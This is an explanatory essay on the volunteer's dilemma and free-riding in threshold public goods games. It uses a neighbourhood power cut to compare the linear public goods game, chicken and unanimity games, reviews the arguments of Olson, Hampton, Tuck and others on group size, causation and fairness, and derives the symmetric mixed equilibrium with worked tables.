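# Free-riding and the volunteer's dilemma when only a few contributors are needed

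## Public goods, free-riding and games with a contribution threshold

Suppose that a street of ten households loses power. The electricity company will send a repair crew as soon as one household calls, and further calls won't bring the crew any sooner. Every household wants someone to call, but calling is a small nuisance, so each would prefer that a neighbour do it. The writer William Poundstone told a story of this kind to explain the *volunteer's dilemma*, according to the game-theory glossary entry *Volunteer's Dilemma* (2006). Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. A "game" is any such situation, and its "players" may be households, firms or states.

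The volunteer's dilemma is a *threshold game*. Each member of a group either contributes or does not, and the group gets a shared benefit only if the number of contributors reaches a threshold, k. In the street example, k = 1. If the company assumed that one or two calls meant blown fuses and sent a crew only after the third, k would be 3. If it required a call from every household, k would equal n, the number of households.

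In this example, having the power back is worth v = 1 to each household, and a call costs the caller c = 0.2. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratio of cost to benefit matters, which here is one fifth. A caller ends up with 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, a household that waits while a neighbour calls ends up with 1, and if nobody calls they all get 0. *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* (Raub, 2022) sets out the standard version of the game, in which the players decide at the same time and independently. If several of them contribute, each bears the full cost, so two callers lose 0.2 each.

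### The repair as a public good

A *public good* is a benefit that reaches every member of a group, whether or not they helped to produce it. The crew cannot mend the cable for the caller without also mending it for the neighbours. As Reiss (2021) explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, economists usually require two properties. Nobody can keep others from enjoying the good, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less of it for the rest. The mended cable has both properties, but the electricity it carries lacks the first, because the company meters it and can cut off a household that does not pay.

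In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) defined a public good by the difficulty of excluding members of a particular group from it. In his example, a parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route and a private good for those who must buy a seat in the stands. The relevant group here is everyone on the dead cable.

*Free-riding* means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. If one household calls, the other nine free-ride. The term implies blame, which fits this case badly because a second call would lower the caller's payoff by 0.2 and achieve nothing. The ten households' total payoff is 9.8 if one calls, 8 if all ten call, and 0 if nobody does. The best outcome for the street is therefore for nine households to free-ride. The risk is that all ten try to, and nobody calls.

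### Three games compared

Where contributions turn into benefits in some other way, free-riding does more harm. The textbook case is the *linear public goods game*, in which every contribution adds the same amount to everyone's benefit and there is no threshold. To fit it to the street, forget the power cut and suppose that each household can hang a lantern outside its door. A lantern costs its owner 0.2 and is worth 0.1 to each of the ten households, the owner included. One household's payoffs are then:

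| Linear public goods game | No other household hangs a lantern | Four others do | All nine others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a lantern | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Do not | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The bottom row is 0.1 higher than the top row in every column, so not contributing is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best for a player whatever the others do. If all ten households follow it, the street stays dark and each gets 0, although ten lanterns would have given each 0.8. With two players, this pattern is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in which individually sensible choices leave everybody worse off. *The Free Rider Problem* (Cullity 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the many-player form as a common source of free rider problems, though not the only one.

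Now back to the power cut, where one call is enough:

| Volunteer's dilemma (k = 1) | No other household calls | At least one other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do not call | 0 | 1 |

Neither choice is always better. A household does better to call if it expects no neighbour to call, and to stay quiet if it expects one to. When there is no dominant strategy, the usual way to work out what players might do is to look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. It is an equilibrium for one household to call while the other nine stay quiet. If the caller stayed quiet instead, its payoff would fall from 0.8 to 0, and a neighbour who also called would drop from 1 to 0.8. There are ten equilibria of this kind, one for each possible caller, and every household prefers the nine in which someone else calls. The rules of the game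 don't determine which of the ten the street will settle on. It is not an equilibrium for no household to call, since any of them would gain by calling, or for all ten to call.

A household may also decide at random whether to call. A *mixed strategy* is a choice between actions with fixed probabilities, such as rolling a die and calling only on a six. If all ten households do this, the *success probability*, the chance that enough of them contribute, is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. Nobody calls on roughly one evening in six, and two or more households pay for the same repair on slightly more than half of all evenings. The volunteer's dilemma also has a *symmetric equilibrium*, in which all players use the same strategy, here the same probability of calling.

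With only two households, the game is *chicken*, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Calling corresponds to swerving, and a night without power corresponds to the crash. In the usual version of chicken, a driver loses face only by swerving alone, whereas a call lowers the caller's payoff by 0.2 whether or not the other household calls. The incentives are still the same, because each driver does best to swerve if the other will not and to drive on otherwise.

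At the far end of the family the company wants to hear from all ten households before it sends anyone:

| Everyone needed (k = n) | At least one other household does not call | All nine others call |
|---|---|---|
| Call | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Do not call | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can free-ride here, because a household that doesn't call goes without the repair along with everyone else. Everyone calling and nobody calling are both equilibria, and all ten households prefer the first. The only problem is whether they trust each other to call. A household gains by calling if it thinks the chance that all nine others will call is above 20%. If it thinks each neighbour is 90% likely to call, independently of the rest, that chance is about 39%, so calling is worthwhile. At 80% each, the chance is only about 13%, which is too low.

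David Hume's two neighbours, who agree to drain a meadow they own in common, are in this position. Hume wrote in the *Treatise of Human Nature* that each can see that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part. Olson noted that if people can bargain beforehand and the good requires a pledge from every member, each can hold out for a bribe. This can't happen in the game in the table, because the households decide without talking.

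In any threshold game, a contributor is *pivotal* if their contribution decides whether the group gets the good, which happens when exactly k − 1 others contribute. With a threshold of three calls, a household is pivotal when exactly two neighbours ring. Calling is then better than not calling by v − c = 0.8. Otherwise it is worse by c = 0.2, because the total either still falls short or would have been reached anyway. The volunteer's dilemma and the game that needs everyone differ only in when a household is pivotal, which is when no others call in the first and when all nine others call in the second. A lantern is never pivotal in this sense, because it adds the same 0.1 however many are already hanging.

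An indivisible good gives rise to a volunteer's dilemma only if c is also smaller than v, so that at least one person would rather pay for it alone than go without. Reiss gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two people, Bob and Sally. Whoever pays alone loses 50, whoever lets the other pay gains 100, and if they split the bill, each gains 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the good is all or nothing and one person could supply it. If the station costs 20 instead, paying alone brings 80, splitting the bill brings 90, letting the other pay brings 100, and going without brings 0, so Bob should pay if Sally will not.

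Whether the volunteer's dilemma counts as a free-rider problem is partly a matter of definition. Cullity classes chicken as a collective action problem, in which conflicting interests can keep people from an outcome good for all of them. He does not class it as a free-rider problem, because he does not think the incentive to withhold a contribution is what endangers the good. This seems too strict for the street example. If ten households each count on the other nine to call about the lights, the lights stay off because each had a reason not to call. Cullity also allows free-rider problems in which not contributing is not a dominant strategy. He notes that a citizen may gain by dodging the cost of a police force that millions support, yet join a local patrol where there are no police.

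The literature has long used "cooperate" to mean volunteering, but Raub objects that cooperation by everyone should mean an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else. If ten people call for help when one call is enough, nine of them could have skipped the call without making anyone worse off. Ten calls therefore fail Raub's test, which makes "contribute" the safer word.

### Olson on group size

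The American economist Mancur Olson disputed the assumption, which he found throughout the social sciences, that a group with a common interest will act on it much as a single person would. He argued that it generally will not, unless the group is small or its members are compelled or separately rewarded. Even the state, which can appeal to patriotism, relies on taxes rather than donations. He concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", for three reasons. Each member of a larger group receives a smaller fraction of the total benefit. Any one member, or any handful of them, is then less likely to gain enough to cover the cost. Organising people, which includes finding them and bargaining over shares, also costs more as their number grows.

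Olson allowed an exception for a *privileged group*, in which at least one member gains so much from the good that it would be worth paying the entire cost alone. He thought one may presume that such a group will get the good. The street is a privileged group because each of its ten households would pay 0.2 for a benefit of 1 if it had to. It would still be privileged with ten thousand households on the cable, because neither the value of light to one family nor the cost of a call changes when more families lose power. Olson acknowledged in a footnote that a large group could be privileged, but called the case "empirically trivial". He added that such a group would get only a minute fraction of the amount it ought to have. That may be true of goods that come in varying amounts, like lanterns, but a repair is all or nothing, so there is no shortfall once the crew has finished.

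In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued that the effect of group size depends on whether the cost of a good rises with the number who share it. They imagined a university department whose members must share all computer terminals. A department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty, so one $500 terminal gives its buyer a tenth of full access in the small department and a hundredth in the large one. To justify the purchase, the buyer would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and $50,000 in the large one. Olson is right about goods like this, but Oliver and Marwell wrote that few public goods behave this way. Lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand do. Their example of a good that takes very little effort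 to provide was a call to the power company about an outage. They said that somebody nearly always calls, and that a bigger outage usually draws more calls, though perhaps from a smaller proportion of the people affected. They offered this as common experience and gave no call records.

They explain the advantage of large groups by sampling. If one person in a hundred is willing and able to supply a good alone, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of containing such a person, a group of a hundred has about a 63% chance, and a group of a thousand is almost certain to contain one. The same reasoning extends to higher thresholds. Earlier research had found that the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of demonstrations on American campuses. Marwell interpreted this to mean that a demonstration needs some minimum number of ready students (k), which stays the same as the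 student body (n) grows, so a big university is more likely to have enough of them.

This answers only part of Olson's argument. Sampling gives the chance that a group *contains* enough people who would act if they had to. On the street that chance is already 100%, but each of them may leave it to someone else. Oliver and Marwell acknowledged that people hold back in this way but did not include this in their calculation.

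A larger group may contribute more in total even if each member does less. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, proved this for groups that lobby against one another. If the burden of effort rises quadratically or faster as a member does more, larger groups are more likely to win, even when the prize is money that the members must divide. This is because many small efforts are then less burdensome in total than a few large ones. A telephone call cannot be split into small efforts, so the result does not apply to bystanders deciding whether to phone for help, but it does show that the incentive to free-ride is not enough on its own to establish Olson's claim.

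In another footnote, Olson conceded that a privileged group can fail. Even if every member would gain by paying the full cost of the good alone, the group might go without it because its members might bargain over the burden and not reach agreement. Without the bargaining, this is the game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann named in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Diekmann distinguished it from other social traps because it has no dominant strategy. Each member is tempted to free-ride, but if everybody does, everybody loses. He connected that outcome with "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of people to help less readily when others are present who could help instead, which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described in 1968.

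## The argument for leaving the work to others

Behind the temptation that Diekmann described lies a short argument, which any member of the group could make:

1. The good reaches me whether or not I contribute.
2. Contributing costs me something.
3. My contribution is unlikely to decide whether the group gets the good.
4. I should choose by the consequences for me.
5. So I should not contribute.

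In the street example, premise 1 is true if it means that the company cannot restore power to the callers alone. It is false if it means that the power will come back whatever I do, because that depends on the neighbours. In the first sense, the premise also applies to goods that are not public goods. Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of tax-funded health care. A hospital could turn away people who do not pay, and treating one patient uses up resources that another could have had, but a tax evader still gets care as long as it is free at the point of use.

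Few would dispute premise 2, though some people like to be the one who helps, which reduces or cancels the burden of helping. Cullity also describes how people hate to be a "sucker" on whose efforts others ride, which adds to the burden and may make them hold back even when contributing would otherwise benefit them. On the street, a household that expects no neighbour to call gains 0.8 by calling, so this feeling would have to weigh more than four times as much as the nuisance of the call to stop the household from calling.

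### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Premise 3 carries most of the weight, and the word "unlikely" is too vague for the job. In a threshold game, a contribution always costs c, but it brings its maker v only when that person is pivotal. It therefore pays if

chance of being pivotal × v > c.

With v = 1 and c = 0.2, a household should call if its chance of being pivotal is above 20%. At 25%, its call will probably make no difference, but it should still call, because the call is worth 0.25 on average and costs 0.2. If a call cost only 0.01, a 2% chance would be enough. The conclusion that the household should stay quiet therefore follows only if premise 3 says that the chance of being pivotal is below c/v. Whether that is true depends on what the neighbours are likely to do.

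The lantern case requires no such estimate, because a lantern always makes a difference worth 0.1 to its owner and always costs 0.2. If this comparison replaces premise 3, the argument is valid without qualification, and a self-interested household can decide without considering what its neighbours do.

In Cullity's summary, the free-rider reasons that if the others are producing the good, it will arrive anyway, and if they are not, one more contribution won't produce it. This common form of the argument leaves out the case where the others are exactly one contributor short. Bovens (2015), in *The Tragedy of the Commons as a Voting Game*, retells an illustration that the political scientist Hugh Ward adapted from Jerome K. Jerome's novel *Three Men in a Boat*. One man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles, and a third rower adds nothing, so rowing is worth the effort for each man only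 when exactly one of the others rows.

### If everyone accepts the conclusion

If all ten households accept the argument, nobody calls. Each household is then pivotal, so premise 3 is false and any of them would gain 0.8 by calling. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, cites Henry Hamburger's 1979 observation that the belief that somebody else will volunteer becomes less true as more people hold it. If all ten households instead reject the argument and call, each would have saved 0.2 by accepting it. A household therefore benefits from following the argument only if at least one neighbour rejects it and calls.

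This reversal occurs only when k = 1. If the company waits for three calls and all ten households are silent, one call achieves nothing, so premise 3 stays true even when everyone follows the argument. Likewise, if all three men in the boat are resting, none has a reason to pick up an oar alone.

Elections behave more like the game with k = 1. In Olson's book, a man who tries to hold back a flood with a pail looks like a crank. Runciman, in *Why Not Eat an Eclair?*, points out that a person alone at a polling station, by contrast, decides the election. Seeing a lone voter, unlike seeing the man with the pail, also gives other people a reason to turn out. But Runciman still sees a puzzle. If people vote to keep turnout from falling that low, each vote counts only by helping to prevent a situation in which a single vote would be decisive.

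Wanting others to do the work is different from refusing to do it. Every household on the street would rather have a neighbour call (1) than make the call itself (0.8), but none would rather spend the night without power (0) than call. With the lanterns, households do refuse, since each would rather leave the street dark (0) than hang the only light (−0.1). An observer sees inaction in both cases, but a household that learns nobody else is going to act will make the call and still won't hang the lantern. Hume thought that a thousand neighbours could never drain a meadow together because each "would lay the whole burden on others". This describes wanting others to do the work, and it doesn't settle how many of the thousand would refuse if the project depended on them.

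### Hampton on goods that come in steps

In *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods* (1987), the philosopher Jean Hampton challenged the habit of equating the free-rider problem with the prisoner's dilemma. She compared the games that arise from different kinds of goods and called them all free-rider problems, because in each one somebody can rationally exploit other people's readiness to contribute, which puts the good at risk.

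Many collective goods come in steps. Half a bridge, for example, is no use to anyone. According to Sollars (2003), Hampton argued that a good produced in a single step gives rise to a *battle of the sexes*. In this game, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. Either place is better than an evening apart, so they need to settle on one. Similarly, the members of a group would all rather settle on some set of contributors than go without the good, though each prefers a set that leaves them out. These outcomes are *coordination equilibria*, in which nobody would be better off if any one player, including themselves, had acted differently. Hampton concluded that people should find it easier to reach a good outcome here than in the prisoner's dilemma or chicken.

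Sollars replied that Hampton gave no condition that clearly separates her examples from chicken, so her claim that steps make free-riding less tempting does not hold as it stands. One possible condition is that a surplus contribution does not benefit those already contributing. If a second household calls about the power cut, the first still loses the full 0.2 and gains nothing, so the outcome with one caller is a coordination equilibrium. In chicken, the driver who swerves is better off if the other swerves too, because then neither loses face. Neighbours who split a repair bill are in a similar position to the drivers, because each pays less when another contributes.

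But even where this condition holds, it gives little support to Hampton's optimism. Each household still prefers the nine equilibria in which someone else calls, and has the same reason to hold out until somebody does. Cullity (2025), in *Notes to The Free Rider Problem*, accordingly classes the battle of the sexes as a collective action problem, not a coordination problem. He reserves the latter term for cases where people lack information but have no conflict of interest.

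Hampton's case against the prisoner's dilemma is stronger. Bovens finds that her analysis of Hume's meadow has the same structure as the rowing boat. People in that position do well if they can settle who will contribute, but may end up contributing nothing if they can't. Hovi shows that even a good without steps can have more than one equilibrium. Neighbours can clear a shared snowy road more or less thoroughly, but once one of them has cleared it as well as any of them would alone, the others have no reason to shovel. The lanterns are still a prisoner's dilemma, as are many real goods to which each contribution adds a little.

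### Tuck on causing what would have happened anyway

Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, challenged the reasoning behind premise 3 in *Free Riding* (2008). People tend to infer "my contribution did nothing" from "my contribution was not necessary", but Tuck denied that this follows. If two police officers are aiming at an armed robber and one shoots him dead, that officer killed him, even though the other would have fired if the first had missed. Tuck held that a contribution is a cause if it belongs to the set of contributions that was actually sufficient for the result.

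In *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014) describe an election in which 9,999 people vote and the winner gets 6,000 votes. The loser has 3,999, so 4,000 votes would have been enough. Tuck assumed that officials count the votes in some order, so that a particular 4,000 of them decide the result. Each of the winner's supporters then has a two-thirds chance of being among the 4,000, even though the margin was too wide for any of them to be pivotal. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had gone further in 1999 and counted all 6,000 as partial causes, since any 4,000 of them would have sufficed. On Tuck's view, a person has good reason to vote when the candidate is likely to have enough votes, even votes to spare. The pivotality test gives almost no reason to vote in that case. According to Runciman, Tuck thought this helps explain the bandwagon effect, in which candidates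 attract more votes once they look likely to win.

Many goods have no exact threshold, and Olson claimed that in a large group one contribution is imperceptible. Tuck compared this with the ancient paradox of the heap. Because no single stone turns scattered stones into a heap, it seems that nobody could build one. But people do build heaps, so Tuck advised acting as if there were a threshold even where nobody can locate it. In Runciman's illustration, a ship's captain can't say at exactly what distance the rocks become dangerous, but would be foolish to conclude that no distance is dangerous.

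Even if Tuck is right about causes, it doesn't follow that anyone should contribute. Jason Brennan (2009), in *Tuck on the Rationality of Voting*, distinguishes a voter who wants to help cause the result from one who only wants the result. Given how everybody else votes, the second voter gets the result just as surely by staying at home, and can watch television as well. The first voter still has to compare voting with other ways to spend the day. If being a cause is worth $50 to this voter and watching the three *Godfather* films is worth $40, voting is the better choice only if the chance of being a cause exceeds 80%.

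Brennan and Sayre-McCord describe a case in which following Tuck could cost a life. Seven coast guards are on call when distress signals arrive from a ship with 140 people aboard and a boat with one. The large rescue vessel needs a crew of six and the small one needs only one. If each coast guard wants to be a cause of as much good as possible, all seven board the large vessel, where each has a six-in-seven chance of belonging to the crew that was sufficient, and nobody goes to the boat. The pivotality test correctly favors taking the small vessel, because a seventh person would save a life there but add nothing on the large one. Brennan and Sayre-McCord acknowledge Tuck accepted that being the only person able to do something is a good reason to do it, so the disagreement may be partly one of emphasis.

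Amadae's different complaint, in *Richard Tuck, Free Riding*, is that the book never properly answers the prisoner's dilemma. The owner of a lantern knows it has an effect but leaves it indoors because that effect is worth less to them than the cost. Tuck thought that people who would rather contribute than see an institution collapse were really playing chicken, and in such cases his position is close to Hampton's. His account of causes seems right about who deserves credit for a repair or an election victory, but the pivotality test is a better guide to whether to make another call.

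### Counting the benefit to everyone

Premise 4 restricts the reckoning to the person who is deciding. If "for me" becomes "for everyone", a pivotal contribution is worth n times as much, and contributing is right if

chance of being pivotal × n × v > c.

For an impartial household among the ten, the chance that justifies a call falls from 20% to 2%. With ten thousand households on the cable, it falls to one in 50,000. Impartiality also reverses the conclusion about the lanterns, because a lantern that costs 0.2 brings ten households a total benefit of 1. An impartial household has no wish to free-ride, since it doesn't mind whether it or a neighbour bears the cost of 0.2. But it still wants to avoid waste, so it has a reason not to call if it is confident enough that somebody else will.

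Olson denied that unselfishness would help in very large groups. Runciman recounts Olson's example of a farmer who grows less grain to raise the price for other farmers. The price doesn't change, so the farmer loses money without helping them. Goods with a threshold are different because most contributions have no effect, but a rare one has an enormous effect. Philosophers disagree about whether the rare case is likely enough to matter. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* lists Peter Singer, Derek Parfit and Shelly Kagan among those who think the expected benefit often justifies contributing, and Julia Nefsky and Mark Budolfson among the critics who think the chance of making a difference is too small.

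Much depends on how quickly the chance of being pivotal shrinks as the group grows. If it halves whenever the group doubles, the chance multiplied by the group's size, n, stays the same, and an impartial person has as much reason to contribute in a large group as in a small one. In a one-sided contest, the chance shrinks far faster. The paper gives the example of a voter in New Jersey, where polls put the better candidate's share of the vote between 56% and 64%. Even a huge benefit to the whole country may not make up for that voter's small chance of casting the deciding vote.

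The paper proposes changing what counts as a consequence. Under *evidential decision theory*, a person should do whatever they would most like to learn that they had done, taking into account what the act indicates about other people. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a prisoner's dilemma in which informing on the other player adds $1,000 to one's own winnings, whatever the other player does, and takes $1,000,000 from theirs. But if there is more than a 50.05% chance that both will choose alike, a player who keeps quiet can expect to end up richer. Similarly, a household that talks itself out of calling has some evidence that nine like-minded neighbours are doing the same. Supporters of the rival *causal* theory still dispute this, arguing that a household should take its neighbours' choices as given because its own decision does not alter them.

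### Fairness when nobody needed the help

If one call brought the crew, the nine households that didn't call harmed nobody, since the caller would have lost the same 0.2 if they had all called. Cullity considers the reply that free-riding at least risks harm, but in a large group the risk is tiny, and no greater than that of most innocent acts. The more usual objection is that free-riding is unfair, because the free-rider takes a privilege while relying on others not to take it.

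Only one of the ten households on the street needs to report a power cut, so nobody can reasonably object when the other nine stay quiet. The charge has to be about who gets to stay quiet. A household that leaves every power cut to the same obliging neighbour takes a privilege that it relies on the neighbour not to take, but a household that stays quiet tonight because it called last time is not doing this.

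It may also matter that nobody asked for the benefit. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who accept restrictions in a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who gain by it. Robert Nozick objected with the example of residents who set up a public address system to entertain the neighbourhood and then demand that everyone take a turn as disc jockey. John Rawls's version of the principle covers only benefits that people accept voluntarily. It would therefore not oblige the neighbours to take a turn, but it would also excuse anyone whose power is restored because someone else reported the outage.

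Cullity describes later writers' answer, which imagines a village threatened by tigers. A fence protects every villager or none, and it is worth much more to each than the wood each must collect. A villager who refuses to collect any therefore seems to act unfairly, even if they never asked for a fence. The repair resembles the fence more than the loudspeakers. But once the fence is complete, another log is as useless as a second call, so fairness can require at most that a villager do a share of the work that needs doing.

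When nobody contributes, nobody free-rides, because there are no contributions to benefit from. Cullity suggests that a group could in theory bring disaster on itself this way without any member having wronged another. That seems too lenient if people are also responsible for what they were prepared to do. Brennan and Sayre-McCord argue that a German who voted for Hitler in July 1932 cannot excuse the vote by saying that one vote made no difference, and that supporters of a bad candidate are responsible for their support even if the candidate loses. By the same reasoning, a household that meant to leave the call to its neighbours is equally at fault whether or not anyone else calls. A household that didn't call because it honestly believed a neighbour already had is not at fault in either case.

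## When one volunteer is enough

A household deciding whether to report the power cut needs some idea of what its neighbours will do. Nash equilibrium requires that every player makes the best choice given their beliefs about the others, and that those beliefs are correct (Osborne, 2017, *ECO316* lecture slides on applied game theory).

The ten equilibria with a single caller meet both requirements. They waste no effort, but they put the whole burden on one household. Drawing lots would even out the burden on average, giving each household an expected payoff of 0.98, but households that decide separately cannot hold a draw.

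The players also have no way to agree on who calls. Osborne considers the equilibrium in which player 1 calls, asks "who is player 1?", and finds it hard to see how such an outcome could come about. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applies the game to animals that spot a predator and can give an alarm call at some risk to themselves. The equilibrium with one volunteer also works there only if the animals settle beforehand which of them will call and when. Diekmann (1985) concluded that there is a definitive answer to what a rational player should do only if the players can talk freely first.

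In other equilibria, some households never call and the rest each call with some probability. For example, two of the ten households could each call with a probability of 80% while the other eight never call, which leaves a 4% chance of a night without power. But the households would have to agree on which two. If they cannot agree on any roles, the only equilibrium left is the symmetric one, in which all ten call with the same probability.

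### Deriving the symmetric equilibrium

Suppose each of n households calls with probability p, and the repair is worth 1. A household that calls gets 1 − c for certain. A household that stays quiet gets 1 unless the other n − 1 all stay quiet too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), so on average it gets 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1).

Since neither everybody calling nor nobody calling is an equilibrium, the two choices must pay the same:

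1 − c = 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)

(1 − p)^(n−1) = c

p = 1 − c^(1/(n−1))

The left side of the second line is a household's chance of being pivotal. In equilibrium this equals the cost, so each household is indifferent between making the call and leaving it to others. With ten households and c = 0.2, p is about 0.164, or roughly one in six.

The street stays dark if all n households are quiet. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which works out as c^(n/(n−1)). For c = 0.2:

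| Households (n) | Chance that a given household calls (p) | Average number of calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.66 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 1.61 | 0.197 |

Each household calls less often when there are more neighbours to rely on. More surprisingly, the extra households don't make up for this, and the chance that nobody calls rises (last column). Osborne explains that nobody calls only if one particular household stays quiet and all the others do too. The chance that all the others stay quiet is always c, because otherwise the household would not be indifferent between calling and staying quiet. The chance that the household itself stays quiet rises towards 1 as the group grows, so the chance that nobody calls rises towards c.

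As the number of households grows, the average number of calls hardly changes, but the number varies more from evening to evening. Two households that each call 80% of the time make about 1.6 calls on average, and they rarely both stay silent. A hundred households that each call 1.6% of the time also make about 1.6 calls on average, but on some evenings four of them call, and on about one evening in five nobody does.

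Harrington (2001) points out in *A Simple Game-Theoretic Explanation for the Relationship between Group Size and Helping* that the probability of success declines but always stays above 1 − c, which is 80% in the street example. The size of the decline in a large group therefore depends on the cost. When Archetti sets the cost of an alarm call at 0.3, the chance that no animal calls is 9% in a pair, 26% in a group of ten and 29% in a group of fifty.

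Osborne infers that people are less likely to report a broken streetlight outside an apartment block than in an area of low-density housing. This conflicts with Oliver and Marwell's impression that a bigger power cut usually draws more calls. If they are right, real households do not follow the symmetric equilibrium, in which the electricity company would get about 1.6 calls on average whether ten households lose power or ten thousand.

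The result holds even when people enjoy being the hero. Harrington's version allows for a person who would rather be the only helper than leave the work to someone else. Suppose a lone caller receives thanks worth 0.3, so that calling alone is worth 1.1, while a superfluous call is still worth 0.8. The chance that nobody calls then rises from about 2% with two households to about 12% with ten. Wasted effort does not explain the pattern either. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that failure still becomes likelier in larger groups when only one of the volunteers has to act.

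### Why nobody gains from having more neighbours

A household that calls gets a payoff of 1 − c, however many neighbours it has. In the symmetric equilibrium, staying quiet gives the same payoff on average, and so does any mixture of the two. Each household on the street therefore has an expected payoff of 0.8, whether it has one neighbour or ninety-nine.

With more neighbours, a household still loses 0.2 on average, but less of that loss comes from the nuisance of calling and more from nights without power. With two households, each loses 0.16 to calling and 0.04 to nights without power. With ten, these losses are 0.033 and 0.167, and with a hundred they are 0.003 and 0.197.

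Diekmann noted in 1985 that a player can secure the symmetric equilibrium's expected payoff without any equilibrium reasoning, just by volunteering. Volunteering is the *maximin* strategy, the one whose worst possible result is best. A household that calls gets 0.8 however badly it has misjudged its neighbours, whereas one that stays quiet may get 0. If all ten households call, their total payoff is 8, the same as they expect from the symmetric equilibrium. This removes the risk of a dark night, but nine of the calls are unnecessary.

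### The best common probability

Suppose that the ten households still cannot assign roles, but that someone could choose a single value of p for all of them. Each household would then get, on average,

1 − (1 − p)^n − pc

because it goes without power if everyone is quiet and pays c whenever it calls. This is largest when n(1 − p)^(n−1) = c. The equation differs from the equilibrium condition only by the factor n. For c = 0.2 it gives:

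| Households (n) | Best common p | Chance that nobody calls | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.018 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.013 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.99 |

With ten households, the best common probability is more than twice the equilibrium one, and it cuts the chance of failure from about 17% to 1.3%. The street makes 3.5 calls on average instead of 1.6, but the better chance of getting the power back outweighs the extra wasted effort. At the best common probability, larger groups do better than smaller ones, because each household can call less often and it is still almost certain that somebody will. Households that decide at random never do as well as they would with a single appointed caller, which would raise the average payoff for ten households to 0.98.

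The two probabilities differ because a self-interested household ignores the benefit to others. In equilibrium, a call is worth 0.2 on average to the household that makes it, which just covers the cost, and 0.2 to each of the nine neighbours, or 1.8 in total. Impartial households would also count that 1.8, so they would call more often.

Archetti gives a formula for the cases in between, in which animals care about their relatives but less than about themselves. It multiplies the chance of being pivotal by 1 + r(n − 1), where r is the relatedness between group members. The formula gives the equilibrium of selfish strangers at r = 0 and the best common probability at r = 1. Ten full siblings (r = 0.5), with a cost of 0.2, would each call with a probability of about 0.31, and the group would fail to raise an alarm only 2.5% of the time. Partial concern for others therefore closes most of the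 gap between the selfish equilibrium and the best common probability. Archetti also considers relatives who share the damage when no alarm comes, so that each suffers less in a bigger group. In most such cases, a group of intermediate size is the most likely to produce an alarm.

A self-interested household would not stick to the best common probability. If its nine neighbours each call with a probability of 0.35, its expected payoff is 0.98 from staying quiet and 0.8 from calling. Diekmann considered whether "superrationality" might solve this problem. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter used this term for the reasoning of players who expect equally rational people to reach the same conclusion they do, and who therefore choose whatever is best if everyone chooses it. Hofstadter (1985) explored the idea in essays on cooperation and nuclear war in *Metamagical Themas*. Diekmann cautioned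 that the superrational choice is not an equilibrium, so it holds only among players who refuse to exploit each other's reliability.

### Symmetry as a prediction

The derivation doesn't show that anyone will play the symmetric equilibrium. Harrington considers it natural to focus on this equilibrium because all the players have the same choices and preferences. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gives a more formal reason. Some theories of how players select an equilibrium, including the one by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, require the selected equilibrium to stay the same when the players are renumbered. The symmetric equilibrium meets this requirement, but an equilibrium in which player 1 calls does not, because after renumbering a different household would call.

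The defence works well for strangers, because if nothing distinguishes one household from another, none of them can work out that it should be the one to call. Neighbours usually know more about each other. One of them may have called last time, be at home all day, or mind calling less than the others do. Any such difference can lead the whole street to expect the same household to call, and the households may then reach one of the efficient equilibria without discussing it.

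Even among strangers, the prediction has a weakness. Suppose a household correctly believes that each of its nine neighbours will call with a probability of 0.164. It then expects a payoff of 0.8 whether or not it calls, so it has no reason to call with that same probability rather than always or never. Doing so only keeps its neighbours indifferent between calling and not calling, which the household has no reason to care about. Diekmann therefore calls the equilibrium "weak". When costs are unequal, the same logic leads to the odd prediction that the household with the lowest cost of calling is the least likely to call.

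One reply is that nobody needs to randomise. The probability can describe the share of people in a large population who always call, while the rest never do. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) uses a standard model of this kind, the *replicator dynamic*, to study a related game. In this model, people are grouped at random, and whichever type gets the higher payoff becomes more common.

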